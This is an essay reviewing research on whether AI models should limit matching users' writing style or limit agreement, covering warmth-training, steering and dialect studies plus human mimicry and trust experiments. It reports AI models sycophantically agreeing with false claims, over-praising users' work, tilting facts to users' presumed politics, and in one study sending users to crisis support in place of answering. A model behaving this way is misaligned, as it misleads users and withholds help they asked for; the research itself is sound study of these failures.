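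In ChatGPT, OpenAI has combined adaptation with user settings. In April 2025 it was instructing the model to match the user's "vibe". On 22 January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a model it has since replaced, "better at adapting its tone contextually". Adapting to context need not mean matching the user, since staying calm with someone who is panicking is also a response to context. In the same note, OpenAI reminded users that they could choose a different base style and adjust warmth and emoji use. Less than three weeks later it announced that the same model would sound "more measured and grounded". The settings provide some of the control that a steady voice is meant to give, but they do not limit convergence, because users who leave them alone get whatever adaptation OpenAI has chosen.

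Models do not always follow written rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec, and another model judged the responses. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and two newer models scored 84 and 87 percent. These figures cover everything from honesty to formatting, and each prompt was a short conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would still follow a rule on tone after an hour with a user who swears in every message.

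## The view that agreement, not style, is what needs limiting

On another view, an assistant can match its user's style to any degree, as long as the user's opinions don't change its own. By that standard, the slangy reply to the user who wanted to quit was fine, because it still advised waiting.

A limit on agreement would require the assistant to reach the same judgment whatever the user hopes to hear. It would not require a set amount of disagreement, since users are often right. Developers can test this by asking a question with and without a wrong opinion attached, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Advice often has no known correct answer, but a developer could describe the same job twice, once as a user who longs to resign and once as a user who dreads resigning, and see whether the recommendation changes.

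Limiting only agreement would let users keep whatever they gain from style matching. But this approach works only if developers can separate style from agreement in practice. If training an assistant to write like its users also makes it agree with them, developers will have to keep undoing that side effect.

### An experiment with praise and agreement

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's manner and its opinions separately. They had 224 American adults each discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, for about six minutes on average. Every version opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view. The two adaptive versions then took the participant's side, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the two constant versions kept presenting both. In each pair, the complimentary version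 was warm and full of praise ("That's an excellent point!"), while the neutral version was professional and avoided praise and emotion.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. Those whose chatbot took their side felt less irritation and resistance (2.09 against 2.75), and those who received compliments felt more as if they were dealing with someone (4.10 against 3.56). How authentic the chatbot seemed depended on the combination of side-taking and compliments.

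| Manner | Stance | Authenticity rating | Participants whose initial view held or hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | Adaptive | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary | Constant | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral | Adaptive | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral | Constant | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreement made the flattering chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang conclude that the neutral chatbot gained trust by adapting its stance and that the flattering one lost trust by doing so. They base this on a statistical model in which stance affects authenticity and authenticity affects trust. Since participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, the model can't establish that one caused the other. The last column is even weaker evidence, because it groups people whose attitudes stayed the same with people who became more extreme, and attitudes overall did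 not change significantly.

The result is still useful to people who want to limit agreement, because it suggests that toning down only a chatbot's manner could make things worse. Twenty-six participants who used the complimentary, adaptive chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". The flattery alerted them to the agreement, whereas a man who used the neutral, adaptive version thought it had agreed with him because he was "making good points". Developers who respond to complaints about flattery, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a GPT-4o update, therefore need to check that they have removed the agreement as well as the compliments.

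However, the experiment did not test convergence, because neither chatbot copied the participant's style. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, as Sun and Wang acknowledge. Participants hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

### Training models to sound warm

The main evidence that style and agreement change together comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer tone, and trained five models on the rewritten answers. The models ranged from Llama-8b, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, to GPT-4o. They then compared each model's answers to factual and medical questions before and after this training.

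Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from starting rates of 4 to 35 percent. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

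Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' errors. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. Warm answers were shorter, but allowing for length barely changed the result. Most importantly, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, and made fewer errors than the warm ones.

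The results for the cold models support limiting only agreement. A developer can evidently change a model's style greatly without making it less accurate or more agreeable. Warmth in particular caused those problems, and warmth in this study included more than style. The rewriting instructions, which appear in the earlier version of the paper (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*), required GPT-4o to preserve every fact and transform "only the style". They called for contractions, an informal register and an inclusive "we", but also for reassurance and "validating their feelings".

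Contractions are purely a matter of style, but validation is partly a matter of stance, because telling upset users that their feelings make sense is a judgment about their situation. The experiment can't show which element caused the harm, though validation seems the more likely cause, since it is already close to agreement.

The warm models also learned one warm voice for every user instead of learning to match each user, which is closer to a steady voice than to convergence. A cap on convergence would not have prevented these errors, and a developer might cause them by giving an assistant a steady but very warm voice.

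### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the damage came from the extra training, not the warmth. Further training can make a model worse at tasks that don't resemble the training material, and chatty conversations don't resemble exam questions. To test this, they trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source Ibrahim and colleagues had used. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of the answers and another on the original answers.

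Training on the original answers lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 percent in both cases. Both papers also include tests of trivia and medical knowledge. Across all three tests and three models, the warm version scored lower than the version trained on the original answers in four comparisons, higher in four and the same in one.

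The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold training only on their larger models and used about a tenth as many conversations as Shi and colleagues, so the extra training itself may have done little harm. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the only model whose general knowledge suffered in the earlier experiments was also the smallest, at 8 billion. Shi and colleagues have shown that extra training can explain the losses in small models, but that doesn't explain why cold training left the larger ones unharmed.

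Some of their own results also count against warmth. They gave models different written instructions about tone, which can't cause forgetting because no training is involved. GPT-4o-mini answered 73 percent of trivia questions correctly when told to be direct, and 62 percent when told to be warm throughout. Some of that drop may be a scoring error, because the software that checked answers against a key may have rejected correct ones written in chatty prose. But the model got its best trivia score when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. The effects also varied a lot between models. The always-warm instruction raised the small Llama model's arithmetic score from 39 to 65 percent but halved its score on medical reasoning.

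Shi and colleagues then tried training models to vary their tone by task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm where users push a view. On a test of whether a model stands by what it believes under pressure, this beat uniform warmth for all three models, with the Qwen model scoring 51 percent rather than 22. The change in style may not explain all of the improvement. Examples of firm replies to pushy users are probably also examples of disagreeing, so the model may have learned to disagree as well as to sound firm.

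None of this eliminated sycophancy. On questions that tend to make a model side with the user, the Llama model avoided doing so 3.7 percent of the time before training and 9.6 percent after the most successful version of the training. So developers probably have to target agreement directly, as proponents of this view recommend.

Warmth itself may not need limiting if the training examples are well chosen. Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that models trained on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users complied with harmful requests less often than models with ordinary warmth training.

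### Agreement and praise inside the model

Another way to test whether two behaviours are separate is to change one inside a model and see whether the other changes too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran this test on three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They recorded a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for replies that showed a behaviour and replies that did not. The average difference between the two sets of replies was a direction they could add to the model's activity to produce more of that behaviour, or subtract to produce less.

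In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pushing along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by about 17 percentage points on average and changed the other two behaviours by at most about 1 point. Praise was less separate from agreement in a small Llama model, where a push that changed praise by 39 points also changed one kind of agreement by 8 points.

Two findings support limiting agreement. A developer can apparently reduce false agreement without making the model contradict users who are right, and praise and agreement can occur separately. But Vennemeyer and colleagues list mimicry and emotional validation among the kinds of sycophancy they did not test, and these are the behaviours closest to matching a user's style and mood.

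The same separation means that a limit on agreement alone would be too narrow. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work without changing the model's position on anything. An assistant could pass every test of agreement and still tell a user that a weak resignation letter is excellent. A sensible limit would have to cover the assistant's opinion of users and their work as well as of their claims.

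### When the user's style changes the answer

A user's way of writing can also change what an assistant does, even when the request is the same. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to an email assistant in various styles and in four varieties of English, and checked automatically that each rewrite still asked for the same thing. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on the requests in three settings: answering questions from an email archive, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools, and doing office email tasks. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with the original wording.

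| Wording of the request | Email questions | Multi-step tasks | Office email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Emotionally charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
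| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |

An asterisk marks a difference that would be unlikely by chance if it were the only one tested. With so many comparisons, a few of the weaker differences may be due to chance. The dialect versions came from software that applied every grammatical rule it could, so they are a harsher test than most real messages. Still, all four dialects scored lower on email questions than the original wording, which scored 92.8 percent. Casual writing didn't significantly lower scores in any setting, but formal writing did in two, so tidier writing doesn't always get better results.

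On the email questions, most of the dialect loss came after the system had found the right message. The model had to answer in one sentence, which left little room to match anyone's style, so a limit on matching would not have helped these users. A limit on agreement would not have helped either, because they had expressed no opinion.

Emotional wording can also lower accuracy without increasing agreement. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. The small Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes pointed users to crisis support instead of answering. Yet the models in the study became slightly more likely to resist a user's view. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models, so the effect of emotion seems to depend on the model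 and its training.

Doctors also meet patients who write in different ways. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that changes in language style affected AI models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians', although the clinical facts stayed the same.

Style can shift an assistant toward opinions that the user has never stated. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examined how models respond to signs of identity in a user's writing. The models were more likely to alter their answers to factual questions to fit a conservative worldview for older users and a liberal one for younger users. A test that adds and removes a stated opinion would miss this, because the models were responding to a presumed one. A developer would have to ask the same question in different styles and compare the answers to catch it.

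### What each side can say to the other

People who want to limit agreement can argue that limiting style addresses the wrong problem. If an assistant changes its advice to suit the user, rewriting that advice in neutral prose leaves it just as bad and, judging by Sun and Wang's experiment, perhaps more convincing. If it answers speakers of Indian English less accurately, using the same tone with everyone may only make the difference in accuracy harder to see.

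Those who want to limit style can reply that Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the style, yet the answers changed too. A developer may catch such a change in factual questions, which have known answers, but miss it in personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily in personal advice as well. Preference training is also likely to keep rewarding an appealing style, and could reward any agreement that comes with it. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) found that users' choices between answers with similar content depended on style, though different groups favoured different styles.

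This is a good argument for being careful with warmth, and especially with validation, but not for restricting slang, punctuation or sentence length. None of these experiments varied how closely an assistant's replies matched each user's style, so they don't show that an assistant that writes "u" for "you" will start to agree with its user. On present evidence, a limit on agreement should also cover praise, validation and presumed opinions, and developers don't need to restrict other kinds of matching to enforce it.

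Even an assistant that never changes its opinions to match the user's will sometimes be wrong, so it may still need to limit how closely it matches the user's writing style if that makes people check its answers less.

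## Trust and scrutiny between people who talk alike

The case for limiting convergence depends on people trusting someone more when that person talks the way they do, and checking what that person tells them less carefully as a result. Evidence for one of these effects is easily mistaken for evidence for both. A driver may like a mechanic who talks as he does, believe that the mechanic means well, and still get a quote from another garage. Matching might even help people check. A patient who reads an explanation in her own words has less translating to do, so she may be more likely to notice that part of it doesn't make sense.

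Pozzi, Bangerter and Mazzarella (2024) distinguish epistemic trust (roughly, trust in what someone says) from practical trust (trust in how someone will act). Much of the earlier research they cite on matching and trust comes from investment games and negotiations, where people mostly need to know whether a partner will deal fairly. But someone who asks an assistant about a medicine mostly needs to know whether the answer is correct.

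### Investment games over text chat

Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008), in *Linguistic Mimicry and Trust in Text-Based CMC* (computer-mediated communication), had 26 pairs of strangers play an investment game by instant messenger. In each round, both players had 60 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot. Kept tokens doubled in value, while tokens in the pot tripled and the players split them equally. If both put in everything, each earned 180 tokens. If only one did, that player earned 90 and the other 210. Pairs therefore earned the most when both shared everything, but each player could gain by keeping tokens back. Small random changes in the payouts made minor cheating hard to detect. The players could chat for up to five minutes after every five rounds.

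Before each round, the players guessed how much their partner would invest. The researchers counted anyone who then invested less than that guess as defecting, and they took a low rate of defection as a sign of trust. This measure is useful because it records what people did when money was at stake. But a player who expects a generous investment and then invests less is betraying trust more than lacking it, so the measure reflects trustworthiness at least as much as trust.

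Pairs who repeated each other's words within a chat defected less, while pairs who repeated words from one chat to the next defected more. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the words repeated within chats included more like "agree" and "invest", while those repeated across chats were mostly "yeah" and "okay". They suggest that people planning to cheat have less attention to spare for their partner's language and fall back on stock responses.

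A year later, *In CMC We Trust* (Scissors, Gill and colleagues, 2009) reported on 62 pairs, including the original 26, so it does not independently confirm the first study. This time the researchers compared the 15 pairs who defected least with the 17 who defected most, and calculated the correlation between the two partners' use of various kinds of words. A correlation of 1 would mean that the partners' use rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 that it was unrelated.

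| What the partners matched on | Pairs who defected least | Pairs who defected most |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in a chat | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Leisure words, such as "game" | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Work words, such as "team" | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Money words, such as "cost" | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Negative emotion words, such as "hate" | −0.06 | 0.59 |

The differences for leisure, work and negative emotion were statistically significant, and the other two were not. The pairs who defected most matched each other most closely in negative emotion. Presumably people who have just cheated each other both complain about it, in which case the distrust produced the matching. In the more cooperative pairs, when one partner used more negative words, the other did not respond in kind. Scissors and colleagues suggest this may have helped repair the relationship, and advise against designing conversational software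 to match an angry user's negative language.

The results for informal style are less consistent. Among the 26 pairs, copying abbreviations such as "u" tended to be associated with less defection, and copying emoticons or exclamation marks made no difference. Among the 62 pairs, copying emoticons was associated with less defection, and copying abbreviations tended to be associated with more. Neither result for abbreviations was statistically significant, and the players rarely used emoticons. A cap on an assistant's matching would probably cover both features, but developers can learn little from these games about how the cap would affect trust.

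Both studies measured matching as it occurred, so they can't show whether it makes people trust each other. It might, but people might also match more once they trust each other, or a good plan for the game might give both players something to repeat.

### Negotiations in which matching accompanied failure

Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, analysed transcripts from US police departments of nine hostage negotiations, four of which ended peacefully. Over whole conversations, the negotiator's and hostage taker's use of 18 kinds of words had an average correlation of 0.46 in the peaceful cases and 0.05 in the other five.

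That big difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical test treated each of the 18 kinds of words as a separate case, but there were only nine negotiations. The difference also nearly disappeared when Taylor and Thomas compared each message with the one before it (0.05 against 0.04). In that comparison, what the two sides matched on seemed to matter more than how much they matched. In the failed negotiations, they echoed each other's negative statements and talk of the past, and the hostage taker more often set the style. In the successful ones, hostage takers more often followed the police negotiator's lead, for example in using positive language and focusing on the present.

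Matching was also linked to good relationships in a friendlier setting. In *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010) asked groups of four to six students to look up answers in almanacs, either face to face or by online chat. They gave each group a language style matching (LSM) score from 0 to 1, based on how similar the members' rates of function words were. Members of higher-scoring groups liked each other more both in person and online, but these groups did better at the task only in person.

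Ireland and Henderson (2014), in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, gave 64 pairs 20 minutes to agree on four issues by instant messenger and told each person to care only about their own gain. Pairs with higher language style matching (LSM) scores were more socially engaged with each other, but less focused on the task and more likely to end without a deal, contrary to what a simple link between matching and trust would predict. Matching early in the negotiation did predict a more positive interaction, but matching later did not.

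In an interview for Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, Ireland said that adopting another person's state of mind doesn't bring people closer if both are "thinking about how they can destroy each other". On this view, a high score for matching language shows that two people are absorbed in their exchange, which may well be a quarrel.

Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues (2019), in *The Cooperation Link*, examined when matching is associated with success. In one experiment, 80 pairs negotiated a job offer. The researchers told half the pairs to earn as many points as possible together and the other half to beat their partner. They also made power unequal in half the pairs by letting the employer see part of the employee's list of priorities. A pair succeeded if it agreed on all eight issues within half an hour. The table shows the average LSM scores.

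| Task | Power | Pairs who agreed | Pairs who ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Equal | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Cooperative | Unequal | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Competitive | Equal | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Competitive | Unequal | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Matching was associated with success when equals cooperated and when unequals competed, but with failure when equals competed and when unequals cooperated. The result for equals who competed agrees with Ireland and Henderson's. Richardson and colleagues explain the pattern by expectations: people expect friends and allies to talk like them, and when someone else unexpectedly does, making sense of it takes effort that they could have spent on the task. In a further experiment with 80 students, matching was again associated with success in competitive negotiations between unequals. In friendly chats, where success meant that both people were willing to meet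 again, matching was associated with success between equals.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding from accommodation theory that listeners care about a speaker's motives. But some of the numbers are very unreliable. The lowest score in the table, 0.71, comes from three pairs. Randomly paired speakers who had never talked to each other averaged about 0.84, so most of the pairs in the table were only slightly more or less alike than strangers. The researchers assigned power and the type of task but only measured matching, so this study can't show that matching helped or harmed anyone either.

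A user and an assistant usually cooperate, but rarely as equals, since the assistant knows more about most subjects and the user decides what to do. If the pattern held for them, heavy matching would be a bad sign, but three experiments this noisy are not enough to base a design on.

### Telling people to mimic

*Early words that work* (Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur, 2011) reports two online negotiation experiments that tested whether matching causes trust by controlling who matched whom. In the first, in Thailand, the researchers told some negotiators to copy the other side's language during the first ten minutes and others to do so during the last ten. The early mimics won more for themselves than either the late mimics or a control group. The second experiment, in the United States with Dutch and American negotiators, produced the same result. Swaab and colleagues concluded from a statistical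 analysis that mimicry worked by making the other side more trusting.

This is the strongest evidence that matching someone's words raises trust, because the researchers controlled who mimicked. The evidence that trust raises winnings is weaker, because they measured trust but did not control it.

In *When Asking "What" and "How" Helps You Win*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in which 42 pairs of students negotiated the terms of a job offer by instant messenger. The researchers told both people to mimic their partner in a third of the pairs, only one person in another third, and neither in the rest. They asked mimics to pick up their partner's jargon, grammar and abbreviations subtly, for example by writing "mate" if the partner did.

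Mimicry was again associated with better deals. Pairs earned an average of 10,800 points together when both people mimicked, 9,050 when one did and 6,909 when neither did. People also felt more rapport with partners who mimicked them. On a scale from 3 to 21, those who were mimicked but didn't mimic back rated their rapport at 16.8, compared with 12.3 in pairs where neither person was told to mimic.

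However, neither trust nor liking differed significantly between the groups, and trust did not explain the better deals, although it had in Swaab and colleagues' study. These results don't establish that mimicry leaves trust unchanged, because at most 14 people were mimicked without mimicking back. Their average trust rating was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.9 in the pairs without instructions to mimic, which would be a large effect if it were real. Muir and colleagues also measured trust with a single question. The study does show that rapport can rise without a clear rise in trust, so a developer who finds that users get on better with a matching assistant can't assume that they also trust it more.

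Matching on question words such as "how" and "why" accounted for the higher joint scores, while matching on function words in general did not. Muir and colleagues suggest that pairs who copied each other's questions learned more about what the other side wanted. Asking "why?" is a form of scrutiny, so matching may have led people to probe more in this case.

One reason to be careful with the results is that the analysis of points left out ten pairs who did not reach a full agreement. Eight of these came from the 28 pairs with at least one mimic, and two from the 14 pairs without one. The difference could easily be chance, but if mimicry does prevent some deals, leaving out those pairs makes mimicry look more useful than it is.

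The instructions differed in more than mimicry. Mimics read that good rapport helps people get a good deal, while everyone else read that they should concentrate on their own plan and best outcome, so the mimics may simply have been friendlier. Muir and colleagues doubt this, partly because no participant who recalled the instructions mentioned rapport as a goal. Muir and colleagues adapted the wording partly from Swaab and colleagues, whose earlier experiments may have the same problem.

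Gonzales and colleagues write that people find it very difficult to manipulate their use of function words, which would make matching in those words a fairly reliable sign of attention. In Muir and colleagues' experiment, pairs of negotiators who both tried to mimic, after only 15 minutes of preparation, had an average LSM score of 0.82, against 0.73 for pairs in which neither did. When only one person tried, the average was 0.75, so a person mimicking alone may struggle to fake this kind of similarity.

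### What the mimic is compared with

Many experiments on mimicry have a flaw that could make mimicry look better than it is. One group of participants meets a partner who copies them, and the other group meets a partner who hardly reacts, sitting still and saying "okay". If the first group likes its partner more, the reason could be that people enjoy being mimicked or that they dislike talking to someone unresponsive.

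Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues (2023), in *Mimicry or Responsiveness?*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked 62 students to make faces showing emotions such as anger or surprise while an actress on a screen tried to guess the emotion. She was supposedly live, but the researchers had recorded her in advance. For some students she made the same face before writing down her guess, for others she made a face showing a different emotion, and for the rest she just wrote. The students then rated how much they liked her from 1 to 7.

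| What the actress did | Average liking |
|---|---|
| Made the same face | 5.79 |
| Made a different face | 5.33 |
| Made no face | 4.79 |

The paper's abstract reports that mimicry differed significantly from both alternatives, but the results section supports only one of these differences. Students liked the actress significantly more when she copied them than when she made no face. The difference between copying them and making a different face could be due to chance (p = 0.127). Kulesza and colleagues still conclude that mimicry raises liking and that its absence doesn't lower it. Their main reason is that making a different face was not significantly better than making none. But that difference was slightly larger than the difference between copying students and making a different face. If the measured differences are accurate, about half of the apparent benefit of mimicry came from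 the actress reacting at all.

Even this comparison may favour mimicry, because someone who looks disgusted when you look happy is reacting oddly. A better comparison would be a partner who responds sensibly without copying.

An assistant that keeps its own style still reads the question and answers it in full. Experiments that compare a mimic with a nearly silent partner will therefore overstate both what an assistant could gain by matching and how much unearned trust a limit would prevent. Muir and colleagues' experiment does not have this problem, because the participants who weren't told to mimic negotiated normally.

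### Mimicry and lies

*You Want to Know the Truth?* (Stel, van Dijk and Olivier, 2009) reports the best-known finding about mimicry and scrutiny. People watched someone who was either lying or telling the truth, and those who mimicked that person's facial expressions and movements were less accurate at judging whether the person was truthful and what the person really felt. Presumably, copying a liar's false smile makes the observer feel a little of the emotion the liar is faking.

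The people who judged badly were the ones doing the mimicking. When an assistant matches its user, the user is the one being mimicked, so this finding doesn't show that matching makes users gullible. It would be more relevant to users who start to write like the assistant, as some do. But the finding concerned faces and movements, and copying an assistant's sentence length is unlikely to make a user feel what a liar pretends to feel.

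In a second paper, *You Want to Know the Truth?*, Muniak, Dolinski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who are being mimicked are honest. A student interviewed 49 people about mathematics for ten minutes. With half of them, she repeated and paraphrased what they said and adopted their tone of voice. With the rest, she said only things like "yes" and "I understand". Everyone then got 12 number puzzles, hid their answer sheet, and told her how many they had solved. Only one of the puzzles had a solution, so anyone who reported two or more was overstating their score.

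Sixty-eight percent of the people she had mimicked did so, compared with 21 percent of the others. In a second experiment with 40 people, a different student either copied participants' gestures and posture or sat still. The figures were 70 and 20 percent. People who liked the interviewer more also tended to claim more puzzles. Muniak and colleagues think that mimicked people may lie to make a better impression, possibly because being mimicked lowers their self-esteem.

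The gap is large and appeared twice, but both samples were small. Some participants may have made honest mistakes, since the puzzles involved finding numbers that add up to ten. The students also knew which participants they were mimicking. Both experiments have the control-condition problem as well, since ten minutes with an interviewer who says little more than "okay" may leave people with no wish to impress her.

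If the effect is real, it suggests that matching has a drawback besides misplaced trust. Muniak and colleagues worry about patients who mislead their doctors, for instance about whether they take their medicine. A user who wants to impress a likeable assistant might do the same and get worse advice, though it is unclear whether people care about impressing software.

Muniak and colleagues also mention a 2015 experiment that comes closer to the question of scrutiny. This time the people being mimicked, as users would be, were worse at judging their partner's emotions. But failing to read someone's feelings is different from believing something false, and users don't need to check an assistant's emotions.

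### Persuasion and noticing mistakes

Researchers have also linked matching to influence. Muir and colleagues cite one study in which people were more likely to agree to a request for money from someone who had mimicked their words, and another in which presidential candidates who matched their opponent's style in debates rose in the polls. These studies provide little evidence about scrutiny, because people who give money to a stranger have not necessarily believed anything false, and the candidates matched their opponents rather than the voters.

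Richardson and colleagues describe earlier research in which suspects who confessed to the police tended to have shifted their language toward the interviewer's. This is again the reverse of an assistant that converges on its user, because the person who converged was the one who gave way. The suspects may also have started to talk like the interviewer because they had already decided to cooperate.

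Negotiation studies may offer better evidence of whether mimicry makes people less cautious. Muir and colleagues suggest that people who trust a mimic reveal which issues matter most to them, and that the mimic can use this either to find a deal that suits both or to take a larger share. Revealing this information is incautious if the mimic exploits it. However, the experiments by Muir and by Swaab measured how many points people won, not whether they believed anything untrue.

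One experiment depended on people noticing a mistake, though its designers did not present it as a study of scrutiny. Richardson and colleagues seated 40 pairs of people across a table from each other, each person with a map hidden from the other. One person, the director, described a route, and the other, the follower, drew it. The director's last map included a street that was missing from the follower's. Nobody told the pairs this, and a pair succeeded only if both people identified the discrepancy within 30 minutes.

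In 20 of the pairs, the two people swapped roles after each map, and 17 of these pairs found the missing street. In the other 20, the same person directed throughout, and only two pairs found it. Among the pairs with fixed roles, those who missed the street had higher LSM scores than those who found it, 0.88 against 0.78. Among the pairs who swapped roles, those who found it scored higher, 0.93 against 0.84, but that difference was not statistically significant.

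Closer matching went with a missed error only in the pairs with a fixed director, which look a little like a user following an assistant's instructions. But the lower score comes from just two pairs. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because two people who have just discovered that their maps disagree will probably stop talking like a guide and a follower. The roles made a much bigger difference than matching did. If anything, the experiment suggests that people catch more errors when they take turns leading.

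None of these studies tested whether people are more likely to accept a false claim or bad advice when its wording matches their own. The study by Pozzi and colleagues comes closer than most, because it examines whether sticking to an agreed name for something affects how trustworthy a partner seems, including as a source of information. But people can rate a partner as trustworthy and still catch the partner's mistakes. A direct test would compare two partners who are wrong equally often and answer equally fully, only one of whom matches the person's style.

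## Trust and scrutiny when a chatbot matches its user

Researchers can test the effects of matching more cleanly with a chatbot than with an actor or a student, because a chatbot can match some people and not others while doing the same job for everyone. So far they have mostly asked people how they feel about the chatbot, and have seldom checked whether people catch its mistakes.

### A chatbot that kept adjusting its style

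Brandt and Wang tested style matching in text with 162 American adults, who each chatted for ten minutes about everyday topics with a companion chatbot called Kagami. Half got a static version, which was always instructed to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". The other half got an adaptive version. Before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a plain-English instruction for the chatbot. If the user's style looked informal and sociable, for example, the instruction might be to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants did not know which version they had.

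The experiment also varied the chatbot's picture. Some participants saw no picture, some chose an animal from a gallery, and some described a character for an image generator to draw. Combining these three conditions with the two styles made six groups of about 27 people each.

Afterwards everyone rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Brandt and Wang had predicted that the adaptive version would do better, but people were more satisfied with the static one, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.009, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if style had no effect). They also found the static version more humanlike (p = 0.022) and more personal (p = 0.046). They rated it higher on trust too, but that difference was just short of significant (p = 0.056). They even rated the static version better at adapting to the way they talked, at 4.14 against 3.74 for the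 adaptive one (p = 0.003).

Brandt and Wang's experiment is weak evidence that matching does harm. It compared the two styles on seven main outcomes. A strict correction for seven comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, and even the satisfaction result would narrowly miss it. But the experiment gives no sign that matching made people happier or more trusting.

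It is also unclear how much matching took place. The two versions' average LSM scores did not differ significantly. The only difference in LSM was that the static version's scores fell over the conversation while the adaptive version's held steadier. One likely reason is that the static version was also a language model, so it would have picked up some of the user's style anyway. Another likely reason is that an instruction to be "casual" leaves out most of the detail in a count of function words. A model can follow it by adding exclamation marks without using articles or pronouns any more like the user does.

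So participants were comparing a chatbot whose tone stayed much the same with one whose tone could change from reply to reply, though both were about equally similar to the user overall. The experiment tests visible shifts in style more than closeness of match. Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifts made the chatbot seem incoherent, but they present this as a hypothesis for later work. Even if they are right, the finding is little evidence of how similar to the user an assistant should be.

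The trust questions covered whether the chatbot seemed reliable, capable and honest, and whether it had the user's best interests at heart, so they mix the two kinds of trust that Pozzi and colleagues distinguish. Participants did not have to judge whether anything Kagami said was true.

The results for the pictures modestly support the idea that people like to have some control. Participants who designed their own character felt more rapport than those who picked one from the gallery (3.96 against 3.53). But neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no picture, so choosing from a gallery may have been slightly disappointing.

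### Voice assistants that match

Two experiments with spoken assistants found that matching was associated with more trust. In the first, researchers at Apple tested whether people prefer an assistant that is as chatty as they are (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019, *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants*). Twenty people, 17 of them men, made requests to an assistant that a researcher operated from behind a screen. The researcher scored each request for chattiness from 1 to 5 and chose the reply with the same score. The tersest reply to a question about the weather was "74 and clear." The chattiest began by mentioning the assistant's "sources" and ended with advice about sweaters and jackets.

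The average trust rating rose significantly, from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 after it on a seven-point scale. But the first rating came from a survey about participants' use of digital assistants, which they filled in before trying this one. Everyone also used the mirroring version last, after one session with an assistant that was always chatty and another with one that was always terse. By then they had spent a good while with a system that understood them unusually well because a person was listening to them. Trust might have risen just as much without mirroring, and there was no control group to rule that out.

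The two earlier sessions suggest that people don't simply want an assistant that matches their own style. Sixty percent of the participants described themselves as chatty, but 70 percent preferred the chatty assistant. The preference was clear for directions, weather and web searches, but not for timers or factual questions.

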